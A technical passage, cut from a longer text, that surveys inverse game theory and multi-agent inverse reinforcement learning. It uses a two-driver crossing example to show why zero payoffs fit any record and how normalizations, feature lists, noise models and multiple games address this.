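A driver may well care about the feature "the other driver moves", but the driver's own action never changes it, so it is idle. If this feature is added, the weights (0, 0, 1) have length one and fit the three-way play, two drivers who always crash, or any other record. Requiring unit length to exclude zero would therefore still allow a trivial payoff.

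Preventing this requires checking the stacked matrix, because checking the features one at a time can miss the problem, as it does with separate features for going and stopping. Suppose the third feature is instead "someone moves", which equals 1 unless both drivers stop and so can change with the driver's own action. The weights (1, −1, −1) then give a payoff of 0 when the other driver stops and −1 when the other driver goes, whatever this driver does.

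If "collision" is the only feature, *g* must be 0. Any negative weight on "collision" fits the three-way play with zero regret, so the observer cannot detect a problem from the fit. The inferred driver dislikes crashes but gains nothing from moving when the road is clear. The benchmark driver does gain from moving, which this feature alone cannot represent.

When "I move" is the only feature, only zero weights fit, as before. The list passes the data-free test, so an observer who excludes zero weights will correctly conclude that no payoff in the model fits. This refutes the combination of equilibrium play and this feature list, but it does not show that the drivers behave irrationally, because the same play is an equilibrium once payoffs also depend on collisions.

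In the plane of *g* and *h*, any single feature that passes the test confines the payoffs to a line through the origin. "Collision" gives the vertical axis, which runs along an edge of the wedge of fitting payoffs, while "I move" gives the diagonal *g* = *h*, which touches the wedge only at its tip. The wedge spans 45 of the 180 degrees of possible line directions, so a quarter of these lines contain a non-trivial fit. The inferred motive therefore depends on the choice of feature. From the same record, an observer who uses "collision" infers that the drivers care only about crashes, while one who uses "I move" finds no motive.

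### Known formulas in simulated and real markets

Goktas and colleagues respond to the zero-payoff problem by treating each payoff as a known function of unknown parameters and looking only for parameter values. They then minimize the players' total gain from deviating. If $\hat s$ is the observed strategy profile, *s* a list of possible deviations and *W* the parameter set, the program is

$$\min_{w \in W}\ \max_{s}\ \sum_i \big[\,u_i(s_i, \hat s_{-i}; w) - u_i(\hat s; w)\,\big].$$

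The inner maximum is zero when the observed play is an equilibrium and positive otherwise. The algorithm alternates between small changes to the deviations that increase the total gain and small changes to the parameters that reduce it, then returns the average of the parameters across steps. If the regrets are convex in the parameters and other technical conditions hold, it finds an approximate solution in polynomial time.

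If *W* contains parameters that make the payoffs trivial, those parameters achieve the minimum whatever the players did. In the example of the two drivers who independently go a third of the time, the features are "I move" and "collision". A driver expects to gain $m = w_1 + w_2/3$ by going instead of stopping, and so gains $(q - \tfrac13)m$ by switching to going with probability *q*. Every step therefore moves the weights parallel to (1, ⅓), until *m* is zero. No step moves them along the line of exact fits, $w_2 = -3w_1$, so their final position on that line depends only on where the program started.

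If the weights stay inside *W*, a start at (1, 0) leads to (0.1, −0.3), which has the benchmark's ratio. A start at (0, 1) leads to (−0.3, 0.9), the reversed preferences of a driver who would rather crash than give way. A start at (0, 0) leads back to (0, 0), and all three answers have zero regret.

The payoffs in the experiments by Goktas and colleagues avoid the zero problem because they contain a known part. In their simulated markets, buyers spend budgets on goods at market prices. Each buyer's objective subtracts the cost of the purchases, a term with no unknown parameter. A buyer with a budget of zero would buy nothing at a positive price, so any purchase rules out that parameter value.

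The same holds for their simulations of Cournot competition, in which only the marginal cost is unknown. Suppose the price is 100 minus total output and each of two firms produces 30 units, so the price is 40. One more unit would sell for about 40 but lower the firm's revenue on its existing output by 30, adding 10 to its revenue. In equilibrium, this must equal the marginal cost. A marginal cost of zero does not fit, because the observer knows the revenue side of the payoff.

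Goktas and colleagues generated 500 instances of each market and checked whether the algorithm recovered the true parameters. The buyers had linear utility (goods are substitutes at fixed rates), Cobb–Douglas utility (a product of powers of the quantities) or Leontief utility (goods are useful only in fixed proportions).

| Market | Unknown parameters | True parameters recovered | Average total gain from deviating |
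|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | budgets | 100% | 0.0018 |
| Linear | budgets and valuations | 12% | 0.0119 |
| Cobb–Douglas | budgets | 100% | 0.0004 |
| Cobb–Douglas | budgets and valuations | 99.6% | 0.0004 |
| Leontief | budgets | 36.8% | 0.2240 |
| Leontief | budgets and valuations | 1% | 0.1949 |
| Cournot (quantities) | marginal cost | 95.2% | 0.0000 |
| Bertrand (prices) | marginal cost | 78% | 0.0011 |

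In the linear markets with unknown valuations, the algorithm finds parameters that reproduce the observed behaviour almost perfectly but are usually wrong. Goktas and colleagues suggest this may be because these markets can have several equilibrium allocations. A simpler ambiguity is that doubling all of a buyer's valuations changes no incentives, because the objective uses the logarithm of each buyer's utility and the doubling only adds a constant.

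The recovery rates also overstate what an observer could achieve with real data. In the buyers' markets and the Cournot and Bertrand simulations, the researchers stopped a run once its parameters came within a relative distance of 0.1 of the true ones, which requires knowing the true values. The Cobb–Douglas result of 99.6% is especially hard to interpret. As the objective is written, doubling a buyer's valuation parameters and halving the budget leaves it unchanged, so equilibrium behaviour alone cannot distinguish the original parameters from the rescaled ones.

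Goktas and colleagues modelled the Spanish electricity market as resellers who set prices for today's and tomorrow's power and consumers who choose how much to buy. They assumed linear utilities to capture substitution between the two days. They searched for parameters and strategies together, penalizing both the players' gains from deviating and the distance between simulated and actual market data. The mean squared error of their price forecasts was half that of the ARIMA model.

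This is evidence about the forecasts more than about the payoffs. The final training data run to December 2018 and the test data start in January 2018, so a year of the three-year test period overlaps with training. The researchers also report the best of five random starts. A penalty for mismatched data doesn't exclude trivial payoffs by itself. If the parameter set allowed them, the program could minimize both penalties by pairing trivial payoffs with strategies that reproduce the data.

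### More is better

Consumer theory restricts the shape of utility instead of specifying a list of features. *The Nonparametric Approach to Demand Analysis* (Varian, 1982) shows how to test whether purchases are consistent with utility maximization, recover preferences and forecast demand without choosing a formula for utility. It builds on a theorem Sydney Afriat published in 1967.

In each period *t*, the observer sees prices $p^t$ and a purchased bundle $x^t$. A utility function rationalizes the data if no bundle that the buyer could have afforded has higher utility than the one purchased. A constant utility satisfies this for any purchases at all. Afriat's theorem therefore needs some version of "more is better", such as the assumption that a slightly better bundle always exists near any given one. The data are then consistent with utility maximization if and only if there are utility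 levels $U_t$ and positive numbers $\lambda_t$ such that

$$U_s \le U_t + \lambda_t\, p^t \cdot (x^s - x^t) \quad \text{for all } s \text{ and } t.$$

The number $\lambda_t$ is the value of an extra unit of money in period *t*. Suppose a buyer purchases two apples when apples cost 2 and pears cost 1, and two pears when the prices are reversed. Each time, the buyer spends 4 when the other bundle would have cost 2. The inequalities become $U_2 \le U_1 - 2\lambda_1$ and $U_1 \le U_2 - 2\lambda_2$, and adding them gives $0 \le -2(\lambda_1 + \lambda_2)$. No positive values satisfy this, so the purchases are inconsistent with utility maximization. If $\lambda_1$ and $\lambda_2$ could both be zero, setting $U_1 = U_2$ would satisfy both inequalities.

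Excluding constant utility requires assuming that more is strictly better, because constant utility satisfies the weaker rule that more is never worse. The strict rule still allows every buyer who always wants more of something, which is a plausible assumption about people buying groceries.

Few games have such an obvious direction of improvement. At the crossing, the observer could assume that going is strictly better than stopping when the road is clear, which makes *g* positive, or that stopping is strictly better than crashing, which makes *h* negative. Either assumption excludes trivial payoffs, but the observer is then assuming part of what they wanted to learn about the drivers' motives.

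Transport researchers have a stronger case for such a rule. Bertsimas, Gupta and Paschalidis (2013), in *Data-Driven Estimation in Equilibrium using Inverse Optimization*, estimate how traffic slows drivers down. They assume that travel time on a road equals its known free-flow time multiplied by an unknown function of traffic relative to capacity, that this function never decreases, and that its value on one chosen road is 1. The function could still be constant, but as in the Cournot example, the known part of the payoff keeps this solution from being trivial, because drivers would then take the route with the shortest free-flow time.

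### Variables that affect only one firm

Economists who study market entry often restrict which variables can appear in each firm's payoff. Under an exclusion restriction, for example, the distance from a market to firm B's warehouse might affect B's profit from entering but have no direct effect on firm A's. Distance then affects A only by changing how often B enters.

Suppose A's gain from entering is 1 if B stays out and −2 if B enters, the same numbers as *g* and *h* at the crossing. If B enters with probability ¼ in distant markets and ¾ in nearby ones, A's expected gain is 0.25 in the former and −1.25 in the latter. Economists can infer such expected gains from how often A enters, once they assume a distribution for A's private cost shocks. The two values give two equations,

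$$\tfrac34 g + \tfrac14 h = 0.25, \qquad \tfrac14 g + \tfrac34 h = -1.25,$$

whose only solution is *g* = 1 and *h* = −2.

Zero payoffs also satisfy the exclusion restriction, because it only sets a weight to zero. The model of the shocks rules them out here, since it implies that a firm with zero payoffs would enter equally often everywhere. The exclusion restriction instead separates A's dislike of competition from A's dislike of the places where competitors operate. If markets near B's warehouse are also 0.5 less profitable for A, the second expected gain falls to −1.75. An observer who trusted the exclusion restriction would then infer *g* = 1.25 and *h* = −2.75, mistaking poor locations for stronger rivalry.

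According to Liu and Lin, exclusion restrictions have helped identify parts of payoffs or beliefs in dynamic games. But an excluded variable is informative only if it changes the rival's behaviour, and rivals may behave much the same everywhere. In Liu and Lin's data on 241 US airline routes where both American and Southwest appear, Southwest is active in 95.4% of the 2,204 route-quarter combinations. Their rank test still classifies some effects of Southwest's presence on American's payoff as identified, but the interval for the most precisely estimated of these effects is 52.7 units wide on the scale of their choice model. American's observed behaviour spans only 8.9 units on the same scale.

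### Testability, transfer and misspecification

Restricting payoffs to known features makes a theory of behaviour testable and lets an observer apply the weights on those features to new situations. A table of payoffs for one game gives no information about another game with different actions. Kuleshov and Schrijvers give the example of drivers who use the same network every day while different roads are closed, and Bertsimas and colleagues want to predict a player's actions in future games.

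Bertsimas and colleagues also prove that a model that fits the existing data well will probably fit new data from the same source. But trivial payoffs fit all data, past and future, so this guarantee is useful only after the observer has excluded them, for instance with the normalization that Bertsimas and colleagues use.

The main objection is that the model has to explain all behaviour through the listed features, so an omitted influence shows up as a preference for something else. In the Cournot example, suppose the observer wrongly believes that each extra unit lowers the price by 0.5 instead of 1. With a price of 40 and an output of 30, an extra unit would then seem to add 25 to revenue, so the observer would infer a marginal cost of 25, which fits the observed output exactly even though the true cost is 10.

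Transfer can fail for the same reason. Suppose each driver at the crossing always has a queue behind them. A driver values moving at 0.4, dislikes holding up the queue by 0.6 and dislikes a collision by 3. The gains are *g* = 1 and *h* = −2, as in the benchmark. An observer who lists only the features "I move" and "collision" attributes the whole gain of 1 to moving. At a second crossing with no queue, the observer predicts the same gains, but the true gains are 0.4 and −2.6.

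Listing the queue as a feature would have exposed the ambiguity. At the first crossing, "I move" and "I hold up the queue" always add up to 1, so equal weights on the two give a trivial payoff, which the data-free test detects. But the test only covers features the observer has thought of.

Bertsimas and colleagues accept that the fitted model need not describe reality and judge it by its predictions. To check the chosen formula, they propose computing the range of functions in a much broader family that explain the data about as well. If these alternatives behave very differently, the observer should interpret the fitted function with caution. At the crossing, with *h* fixed at −1, "collision" alone gives *g* = 0, while adding "I move" allows any *g* from 0 to 1, so the finding that drivers gain nothing from moving came from the choice of features. The check would not show whether drivers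 care about the queue, because impatience and concern for the drivers behind produce exactly the same gains at the crossing where the observer collected the data.

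## Judging payoffs by the behaviour they predict

Normalizations, margins and feature lists all restrict the payoffs. An observer can instead require payoffs to predict how often each joint action will occur. Zero payoffs fit any record because they make every joint play an equilibrium, so they give no reason to expect one joint action over another. A rule that turns payoffs into a single prediction will therefore usually predict uniform play from zero payoffs, which does badly whenever actual play is not uniform.

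The usual score is the log loss, which is the negative base-2 logarithm of the predicted probability of what happened, averaged over all observations and measured in bits. At the crossing, a uniform prediction gives each of the four joint actions a probability of ¼, so it has a loss of 2 bits per observation whatever the drivers do. Predicting the observed frequencies of the three-way play gives an average loss of log₂ 3, or about 1.585 bits, and no other prediction has a lower average loss on that record.

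Most payoffs allow many equilibria, so the observer needs a rule for choosing one. A natural choice is the correlated equilibrium with the highest entropy, which spreads probability as evenly as the deviation inequalities allow. The table shows this rule's predictions for three payoffs and their scores on the three-way play.

| Payoffs | Both stop | Only the first goes | Only the second goes | Both go | Log loss |
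|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero, or any other trivial payoff | 0.250 | 0.250 | 0.250 | 0.250 | 2.000 |
| Benchmark, *g* = 1 and *h* = −2 | 0.258 | 0.297 | 0.297 | 0.148 | 1.820 |
| Collision only, *g* = 0 and *h* = −1 | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0 | 1.585 |

The benchmark payoffs predict behaviour better than zero payoffs but worse than payoffs that penalise only collisions (*g* = 0). Benchmark drivers gain enough from moving to obey a signal to go even if it leads to a crash one time in three, and in the highest-entropy equilibrium it does lead to a crash that often. Drivers with *g* = 0 would accept no risk of a crash. The score therefore depends on both the payoffs and the rule for choosing an equilibrium, so wrong payoffs can score better than correct ones if they lead the rule to select an equilibrium closer to the observed behaviour.

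### Predictions that hold up under every payoff

Waugh and colleagues avoid having to choose one payoff. They look for a prediction $\hat\sigma$ that has no more regret than the observed play σ under any weights in a set *K*:

$$\text{Regret}(\hat\sigma \mid w) \le \text{Regret}(\sigma \mid w) \quad \text{for every } w \in K.$$

Regret here is the most that any player could gain on average from any single switch, or zero if no switch would help. Waugh and colleagues assume only that the players prefer joint play with less regret under their true weights, not that they reach an equilibrium. If a prediction had more regret than the observed play under the true weights, the players would prefer what they actually did to the predicted behaviour. The observer does not know the true weights, so the condition covers all the candidate weights.

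Zero weights, like any other trivial weights, reduce the condition to 0 ≤ 0, so they don't constrain the prediction. Other methods have to exclude zero from the candidates, but this theory requires *K* to contain it, because Waugh and colleagues use zero weights in the proof that makes the problem tractable by replacing the infinitely many conditions with linear ones. When *K* contains all weights, the average change in features that each deviation would cause under the prediction must equal some weighted average of the changes that deviations would cause under the observed play. When *K* contains only non-negative weights, the predicted change need only be at most such an average in every feature.

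With all weights allowed, the only prediction that satisfies the condition at the crossing is the three-way play itself. Three candidate payoffs are enough to show this:

- Under *g* = 0 and *h* = −1, the observed play has no regret, but any collision would cause some. The prediction therefore contains no collisions.
- Under *g* = 0 and *h* = 1, a driver regrets stopping whenever the other goes. The observed regret is ⅓, so each outcome in which exactly one driver goes can have a probability of at most ⅓.
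- Under *g* = 1 and *h* = −1, the observed play has no regret. Both drivers can therefore stop no more often than either driver goes alone.

The probabilities must add up to 1, so each of the three outcomes has a probability of ⅓. The second of these payoffs describes a driver who likes to crash, but it can help with the prediction even if nobody believes such a driver exists.

A smaller *K* imposes fewer conditions, which can worsen the prediction if *K* leaves out the true payoffs. Suppose the observer allows only non-negative weights on "I move" and "collision". The benchmark requires a weight of −3 on "collision", so it lies outside *K*. The uniform prediction now satisfies every condition, and the method returns it because it has the highest entropy. Its log loss is 2 bits. If the observer replaces "collision" with "no collision", non-negative weights can express the benchmark, and the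 method returns the three-way play.

In larger games, many predictions usually satisfy the conditions, and Waugh and colleagues choose the one with the highest entropy. They show that this choice minimizes the worst-case log loss when the true play could be anything that meets the same conditions. The solution has the form

$$\hat\sigma(a) \propto \exp\Big(-\sum_{f} r_f(a \mid \theta_f)\Big),$$

where $r_f(a \mid \theta_f)$ is what a player would gain from deviation *f* at the joint action *a* under the weights $\theta_f$. Joint actions with high regret receive low probability. If every $\theta_f$ is zero, the prediction is uniform.

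Each deviation has its own weight vector, so the solution contains no single preference. A driver at the crossing has one vector for switching from Go to Stop and another for switching from Stop to Go, and the two can describe quite different tastes. In the 2011 version of the method, Waugh and colleagues combine the vectors into a single estimate. They allow small violations of the conditions, which amounts to capping the total size of the vectors at a number *C*. They then average the vectors, weighting each by its share of *C* and assigning any unused share to a vector of zeros. They advise setting *C* at least as high as the size of the true weights, which is 1 + 3 = 4 for the benchmark.

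With *C* = 4, one solution at the crossing gives each driver's switch from Go to Stop a weight of 0 on "I move" and −2 on "collision", and gives the switch from Stop to Go zero weights. The predicted collision rate is 0.6%, and the log loss is 1.594 bits, close to the minimum of 1.585. The averaged preference also has weights of 0 and −2. These weights describe a driver who cares only about collisions, so the estimate misses the drivers' gain from moving even though the prediction is almost perfect.

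### Routes, markets and hotels

In the experiment with seven simulated drivers, each driver records travel time, distance, fuel use and time spent stopped. The drivers care mainly about travel time and slightly about fuel, and they play a correlated equilibrium that comes close to maximizing their total payoff. Waugh and colleagues' method predicts nearly as well after 16 observations as it ever does. A table of observed frequencies predicts better only after about 10,000. The method needs few observations because it estimates only the average feature changes for each deviation, and the number of observations this requires grows logarithmically with the number of deviations and features. The frequency table requires estimates of more than 16,000 separate probabilities.

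Waugh and colleagues also transferred the behaviour to four altered versions of the game. They compared their method with logistic regression, which assigns probabilities to joint actions directly from the features, without accounting for what a player could have gained by deviating. Lower losses are better, and the true behaviour has a loss of about 2.7.

| Change to the game | Logistic regression | Waugh and colleagues |
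|---|---|---|
| A new road | 4.177 | 3.093 |
| An eighth driver | 4.060 | 3.477 |
| Fuel matters more | 3.498 | 3.137 |
| Roadworks on the main road | 3.345 | 2.965 |

Transfer needs a further assumption, that payoffs with low regret in the old game also have low regret in the new one. Trivial payoffs can make this assumption impossible to satisfy. In the earlier example of a crossing where each driver always has a queue behind them, equal weights on "I move" and "I hold up the queue" are trivial. At a crossing without queues, the same weights reward moving. Neither these weights nor their negatives cause regret at the first crossing, so under the assumption neither should cause regret at the second. No prediction can achieve this, because a driver who stops has regret under the original weights and a driver who moves has regret under their negatives. Waugh and colleagues allow for such conflicts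 by letting the program violate the conditions with a penalty.

Their 2013 version adds two sets of real decisions. One comes from a laboratory experiment in which groups of four students repeatedly chose whether to enter a market whose returns fell with the number of entrants. Four players with two actions have 16 joint actions, so a uniform prediction has a log loss of 4 bits. The experimenters had drawn the game's parameter so that the equilibrium entry rate would average 50%, which makes the Nash prediction roughly uniform too. Zero payoffs would therefore predict about as well as the true payoffs combined with Nash equilibrium. The frequency table did only slightly better than 4 bits. With expected payoff as its only feature, Waugh and colleagues' method clearly outperformed the table. Once the researchers added features that summarized earlier rounds, logistic regression nearly matched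 their method, and it did better on small samples.

The other data set covers six mid-priced hotel chains in 40 Texas counties over fifteen years. Each quarter, a chain could open a hotel, close one or do nothing, which gives 729 joint actions. In more than 80% of the observations, no chain acted. Zero payoffs give a uniform prediction, with a log loss of 9.5 bits, whereas a frequency table without any features has a loss of about 1.58 bits, so zero payoffs are very easy to beat here. Waugh and colleagues used the frequency table as the baseline. They also tested a version of their own method that requires the predicted regret for each deviation to match the observed regret. It improved on the baseline by 6.3%, compared with 2.6% for logistic regression and 4.3% for a method that treated each chain as a lone decision-maker.

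The three methods predicted equally well whether any chain would act. They differed only in how well they predicted which chain would act, where competition between chains should matter most. The results date from the early 2010s, and the baselines were the standard methods of that time. The results support using regret for prediction, but they do not test whether the method recovers preferences, because nobody knows the hotel chains' true payoffs.

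### Noisy players

A quantal response equilibrium gives every player a single payoff function and ties it directly to choice frequencies. Players choose better actions more often but not always, and each player's choices are a noisy response to how the others actually behave. In the most common version, the logit model, the probability of action *x* is

$$p(x) = \frac{e^{U(x)/\tau}}{\sum_y e^{U(y)/\tau}},$$

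where $U(x)$ is the expected payoff of *x* and τ is the noise level. The same formula describes a player who maximizes expected payoff plus τ times the entropy of their own choices. If all actions have the same expected payoff, the player chooses each equally often. Zero payoffs and every other trivial payoff therefore predict uniform play.

Consider again the two drivers who independently go a third of the time. Taking the logarithm of the ratio between the two choice probabilities gives

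$$\tfrac23 g + \tfrac13 h = \tau \ln\frac{1/3}{2/3} = -0.693\,\tau.$$

With τ = 1, this becomes 2*g* + *h* = −2.08. The payoffs that fit still form a line, but it no longer passes through zero. As the noise vanishes, the line moves back to *h* = −2*g*, the answer for perfectly rational players, and zero fits again. For a given noise level, the line's distance from zero comes entirely from the drivers stopping more often than they go.

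Fixing the noise level τ also fixes the scale of the payoffs, because doubling both the payoffs and τ leaves the prediction unchanged. Setting τ = 1 is therefore a normalization, but unlike requiring the weights to sum to one, it does not force the observer to guess any signs. If τ is left free, the observer cannot recover the scale but can still reject zero payoffs, because they predict uniform play at every noise level.

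Noise removes less of the other ambiguity. Reversing all of a driver's payoffs now raises the predicted frequency of going from one third to two thirds, so exact reversals no longer fit. But the line still contains both *g* = 1 with *h* = −4.08 and *g* = −3 with *h* = 3.92, and a driver with the second pair of values would rather crash than give way. The benchmark is not on the line, because benchmark drivers with this much noise would go 43% of the time.

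Zero payoffs also fit the observed behaviour if play happens to be uniform. Drivers with *g* = 1 and *h* = −1, the gains from the UPC slides, would each go half the time when τ = 1. All four joint actions would then occur equally often, and zero payoffs would predict this as well as the true ones. The same is true of rock-paper-scissors.

The model also assumes that the players choose independently, which is wrong for the three-way play. The best independent prediction has each driver going a third of the time, with a loss of 1.837 bits. This is better than the prediction from zero payoffs, but still well above 1.585 bits because it predicts a collision at one crossing in nine. Changing the payoffs cannot fix this, because the model leaves out the signal.

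### Only averages over the opponent's actions

Freihaut and Ramponi (2025), in *On Feasible Rewards in Multi-Agent Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, use the stag hunt to show how much noise adds. Two hunters each choose Stag or Hare, and catching a stag takes both of them. A hunter receives *A* if both choose Stag, *B* for choosing Hare while the other chooses Stag, *C* for choosing Stag while the other chooses Hare, and *D* if both choose Hare. The true values are *A* = 3, *D* = 1 and *B* = *C* = 0, so it is an equilibrium for both to choose Stag or for both to choose Hare.

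Suppose first that the hunters are perfectly rational and the observer sees them always choose Stag. The only condition on each hunter's payoffs is that *A* is at least as large as *B*. A hunter's payoffs when the other chooses Hare can take any values. Freihaut and Ramponi give one set of fitting payoffs that makes Stag the better choice whatever the other hunter does, which removes the Hare equilibrium. Another set creates new equilibria in which the hunters choose different animals. Neither set is trivial, but predictions from either could be badly wrong after a change in the game.

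Requiring the payoffs to reproduce every equilibrium of the true game would exclude such cases, but Freihaut and Ramponi note that equilibria are too hard to compute. They use noisy play instead, partly because it can leave a single equilibrium if there is enough noise. With τ = 0.1 for both hunters, the true payoffs would still allow one equilibrium in which both almost always choose Stag and another in which both almost always choose Hare. The inference uses only observed frequencies, so it works in either case.

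In their example, one hunter chooses Stag with probability 0.78 and the other with probability 0.89, and the observer knows that the inverse noise levels 1/τ are 0.5 and 1. Taking logarithms as before gives one equation per hunter:

$$0.89\,(B-A) + 0.11\,(D-C) = -2.53, \qquad 0.78\,(B-A) + 0.22\,(D-C) = -2.09.$$

The solution is *B* − *A* = −2.97 and *D* − *C* = 1.03, which matches the true values of −3 and 1 apart from rounding. Freihaut and Ramponi print the first difference as 3, and elsewhere they use the symbol for inverse noise to mean noise. The payoffs produce the frequencies only if the first difference is −3 and the symbol means inverse noise.

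The calculation works because of two assumptions. The first is that the hunters have the same payoffs, which lets the observer combine an equation from each of them. Without shared payoffs, the observer would have only one equation for each hunter's two unknown differences. The second is that the hunters have different noise levels. With equal noise, both would choose Stag equally often in the symmetric equilibrium, and the two equations would be identical. Even with both assumptions, the non-strategic part of the payoffs remains unknown.

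In general, if the opponent takes action *b* with probability ν(*b*), the frequency of action *a* reveals only

$$\sum_b \nu(b)\,u(a,b) = \tau \ln p(a) + \text{a constant}.$$

The left-hand side is the payoff of *a* averaged over the opponent's actions. Freihaut and Ramponi conclude that noise identifies these averages but not the individual payoffs. A player with *k* actions gives *k* − 1 equations, whatever the size of the payoff table. If the drivers in the seven-driver game chose independently, a driver's four route frequencies would give three equations, while the payoffs that affect behaviour have 12,288 dimensions.

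Freihaut and Ramponi also study payoffs that split into one term for a player's own action and another for the opponent's. In a zero-sum game with such payoffs, noisy play determines the payoffs up to an additive constant. At the crossing, a split payoff would make *g* = *h*, because the gain from going could not depend on what the other driver does. Combined with 2*g* + *h* = −2.08, this gives *g* = *h* = −0.69. The observer then gets a unique answer, a mild dislike of moving, because the assumption rules out any concern about collisions.

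### Good predictions from the wrong payoffs

Restricting the payoffs to a short list of features can make up for information missing from the averages. The rank condition of Liao and colleagues holds when the averaged feature differences determine all the weights. In a zero-sum game where one player has *m* actions and the other has *n*, there are *m* + *n* − 2 equations in total, so the condition fails whenever there are more weights than equations.

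Liao and colleagues tested both cases in simulation, drawing between 1,000 and a million pairs of actions and repeating each run 100 times. In the first game, the players had four and six actions, and the payoffs had two weights. The rank condition held, and the error in the weights fell roughly in proportion to one over the square root of the sample size. In the second game, both players had six actions and the payoffs had six weights. Too few of the ten equations were independent to determine the weights, and the estimates did not converge to the true values, although the predicted play still converged to the true play.

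The same gap appeared in a game with six steps and four states. Increasing the recorded episodes from 10,000 to 100,000 reduced the average error in the predicted play by about two thirds, from 0.0071 to 0.0024, but reduced the average error in the rewards by only about two fifths, from 2.46 to 1.44. The sizes of the two errors are not comparable because they are on different scales, but predicting play well evidently does not guarantee accurate payoffs.

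When the rank condition fails, Liao and colleagues keep a whole set of weights that fit, and they mention choosing the smallest as a natural way to get one answer. At the crossing, the smallest gains on the line 2*g* + *h* = −2.08 are *g* = −0.83 and *h* = −0.42. A driver with these gains prefers to stop even when the road is clear. The line excludes zero payoffs, but choosing the smallest payoffs still moves the estimate towards zero, and here it gives *g* the wrong sign.

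Whether this matters depends on how the payoffs will be used. Bergerault, Kone and Ramponi (2026), in *Learning Rewards in Strategic Games*, consider a leader who commits to a strategy and a noisy follower who responds, such as rangers planning patrols against poachers. The leader only needs payoffs accurate enough to choose a good strategy. Bergerault and colleagues prove that watching the follower's response to a single strategy may not be enough even for this. For any noise level, there is a game in which the leader cannot guarantee a loss below some fixed amount with probability above one half, no matter which strategy produced the data or how many observations the leader has.

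The crossing example shows how this can happen, because a line of payoffs fits the data. A driver with *g* = 1 and *h* = −4.08 and a driver with *g* = −1 and *h* = −0.08 behave identically when the other driver goes a third of the time. If the other driver always stopped, the first would go 73% of the time and the second 27%. Recording more crossings of the same kind would not help to distinguish them. Bergerault and colleagues address this by letting the leader vary the strategy, so that the data cover several kinds of opponent behaviour.

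### Free noise and free irrationality

All of these results assume that the observer knows the distribution of the noise. *On the Empirical Content of Quantal Response Equilibrium* (Haile, Hortaçsu and Kosenok, 2007) drops this assumption. It models noise as a random amount, zero on average, added to the payoff of each action before the player picks the action with the highest total. In the logit model, these amounts are drawn independently for each action from one particular distribution. The paper proves that if the observer may choose the distribution, quantal response equilibrium can explain any play in any finite game, provided each player takes every action some of the time and the players choose independently.

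"Any finite game" includes one in which all payoffs are zero. Suppose the noise on Stop is +½ or −½ with equal chance, and the noise on Go is +2 with probability ⅓ and −1 with probability ⅔. Both have mean zero. A driver with zero payoffs then goes exactly when the noise on Go is +2, which is a third of the time. The trivial explanation again fits the frequencies perfectly, because the shape of the noise now determines them, as the payoffs did before.

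This can still happen when the noise on each action must have the same distribution, if the amounts can be correlated. Suppose the noise on Stop is uniform between −3 and 3, and the noise on Go is that amount plus 4, minus 6 if the sum exceeds 3. The noise on Go is then also uniform between −3 and 3, but it exceeds the noise on Stop only when the noise on Stop is below −1, which again happens a third of the time.

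The same freedom exists if the observer drops the noise and allows any relation between payoffs and choices. Three accounts then explain the three-way play equally well. In the first, the drivers have the benchmark payoffs and obey the signal because that is the better of their two actions. In the second, they have the reversed payoffs and always choose the worse action. In the third, they have zero payoffs and a habit of following the signal. No further observations of this crossing could separate these accounts, because all three predict the same action after every recommendation. Preferring the simplest account does not clearly favour the benchmark either, because "follow the signal" is shorter than a payoff table with a rule for maximizing it.

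Haile and colleagues conclude that a good fit in one game is uninformative unless the observer restricts the noise in advance. They do not see their theorem as a criticism of quantal response equilibrium. Fairly weak restrictions on the noise are enough to exclude trivial payoffs. If the noise terms are independent and have the same distribution for every action, actions with equal expected payoffs are equally frequent, whatever that distribution is. A driver who goes a third of the time must then expect to lose by going, so (2*g* + *h*)/3 is negative, which rules out zero payoffs. The size of the loss still depends on the distribution. With standard normal noise on each action, 2*g* + *h* would be −1.83 instead of −2.08.

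If the observer fixes the distribution completely, the frequencies uniquely determine the differences in average payoff, a result that Haile and colleagues credit to the economist Steven Berry. But the model fits any frequencies strictly between 0 and 1, so the observer cannot use the data to detect a mistake in the assumed distribution. In laboratory work with known payoffs, the logit model can fail because a single noise parameter has to fit all the choice probabilities. An observer who can also choose the payoffs loses most of this ability to test the model.

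Laboratory experiments therefore offer one way to learn about noise before studying players with unknown payoffs. But the experimenter knows only the money at stake, not how much the players value it. Haile and colleagues cite an experiment on an asymmetric version of matching pennies, a game in which one player wins if two coins match and the other wins if they differ. Goeree, Holt and Palfrey rejected independent, identically distributed noise in that experiment, but they could fit the data after adding a parameter for risk aversion. The poor fit without that parameter could be due to the model of noise or to the assumption that payoffs equal money.

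Observers can also allow for specific kinds of irrationality. *Bounded Risk-Sensitive Markov Games* (2020) infers reward weights together with each agent's attitude to risk and depth of reasoning, which is the number of rounds of "what will the other expect me to do" the agent works through. The rewards are weighted sums of known features, and a fixed formula connects all the parameters to behaviour. This allows for more realistic agents than the logit model alone, but the formula cannot represent the drivers who obey out of habit or always choose the worse action, so the method excludes them by assumption.

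Haile and colleagues propose tests that restrict how the noise can change from one game to a related one. Suppose the city introduces the fine of 2 units for going. Drivers with zero payoffs and the two-valued noise described above would now go only when the noise on Go is +2 and the noise on Stop is −½, which happens one time in six. If the noise stays the same, only records from after the fine could refute that prediction.

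## Observing several games or opponents

When a fine is introduced at a crossing, drivers play one game before it and another after it. If their preferences stay the same, a single payoff function has to explain both records. Feik and colleagues pose the inverse problem this way, with one parameter vector that must make all the observed play close to equilibrium, although each observation has its own circumstances and permitted actions. A longer record of one game is less useful, because it helps locate the set of payoffs that fit, at a speed Barbara and colleagues study, but only further games can make that set smaller.

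### More inequalities with zero on the right

Each game adds its own deviation inequalities, and the payoffs must satisfy all of them. For example, if the city tries three signals at the crossing in turn and the drivers obey each one, the drivers' payoffs must satisfy the inequalities from all three signals.

| Signal | What obedience requires |
|---|---|
| Both stop, or either goes alone, a third of the time each | *g* ≥ 0 and *g* + *h* ≤ 0 |
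| Both stop 50% of the time, each goes alone 25% | *g* ≥ 0 and 2*g* + *h* ≤ 0 |
| Both stop 25% of the time, each goes alone 30%, both go 15% | 2*g* + *h* ≥ 0 and 5*g* + 6*h* ≤ 0 |

Together, these conditions leave only *h* = −2*g* with *g* ≥ 0, which narrows the wedge to a single ray with the benchmark's ratio and sign. Equilibrium play alone cannot narrow the set further, because it does not identify the scale of payoffs. The ray includes zero, so zero payoffs still fit all three records.

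A trivial payoff fits any number of games, because it turns every added inequality into a tie. If the observer describes payoffs by features, a new game can rule out some trivial weights. For example, behaviour at a crossing without queues can contradict equal weights on "I move" and "I hold up the queue". Setting every weight to zero, however, still fits every game.

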